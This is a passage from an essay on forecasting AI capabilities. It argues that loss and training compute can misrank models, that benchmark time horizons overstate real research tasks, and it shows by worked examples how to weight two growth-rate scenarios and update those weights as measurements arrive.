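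A forecast based on loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, clearly better than o3's 0.902, but it scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size. Forecasters had good reason to stop using loss to predict ability once o1 appeared, since o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher.

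Forecasts based on compute have the same problem. Kaplan writes that Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that public estimates of their compute were usually too high. backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A 2023 US executive order had set 10^26 operations as the threshold at which companies had to report a new model to the government. Anyone using that threshold to predict when very capable models would appear would have missed some of the leading models of 2026, even though those models may have followed the trend in test scores.

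Test scores are an uncertain guide to practical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from the capabilities index with the length of real research tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The comparison does not show that the tests are wrong, since researchers may give agents harder or vaguer tasks than test designers do. But because the gap is so large, a good reason to change a forecast of test scores does not by itself justify the same change to a forecast of how much research AI will do.

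Yudkowsky's 2021 position is an extreme case of the same distinction. He expected AI's abilities to break sharply from their trend, but thought world economic output might stay on its trend until very late because regulation and slow adoption would hold back most practical uses. Someone could therefore agree with him about the technology without changing their economic forecast.

### Mixing two growth rates

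Forecasters can give each possible growth rate a probability and combine the results, rather than either keeping the trend or dropping it. For example, someone in late 2024 who knows METR's seven-month doubling time might think there is a 30% chance that reasoning models will halve it to 3.5 months.

Over two years the old rate gives 11-fold growth and the faster rate gives 116-fold growth. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is:

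0.70 × 11 + 0.30 × 116 = 42-fold

Even a 10% chance of the faster rate would raise the average to about 21-fold, almost twice the old forecast, so a development far too doubtful to reverse the forecast can still change it a lot.

No single number describes this forecast well, because growth will probably be close to 11-fold or 116-fold, and 42-fold is unlikely under either rate. The best single figure depends on the scoring method, as it did for forecasts about patients and prisoners. If the score penalizes the squared error in doublings, the best forecast is the probability-weighted average of 3.4 and 6.9 doublings, which is 4.5 doublings or about 22-fold growth. Its expected loss is 2.5, compared with 3.5 for keeping the old trend and 8.2 for switching completely.

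Reporting the probabilities is more useful for most decisions. A company deciding whether to build a power station that it would need only if growth exceeded 30-fold should know that the chance of such growth is about 30%. Probabilities also show the risk of a slowdown, which an average can hide. If the forecaster moves 10 percentage points of probability from the old trend to a complete halt, the average falls only from 42-fold to 41-fold, because the fast case dominates it, but the chance of less than fourfold growth rises from under 1% to about 10%.

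The weights should then change as results arrive. Suppose, as before, that measurements typically differ from the true trend by a factor of 1.5 and that their errors are independent. If a measurement after six months falls exactly on the faster line, the likelihood ratio is about 2.9, and the probability of the faster rate rises from 30% to 56%. If it falls on the old line instead, the probability drops to 13%. If the first measurement falls on the faster line and a second one does too after a year, the probability rises from 56% to 99%. A sceptic who started at 5% would reach 13% after the first of these measurements and 92% after the second.
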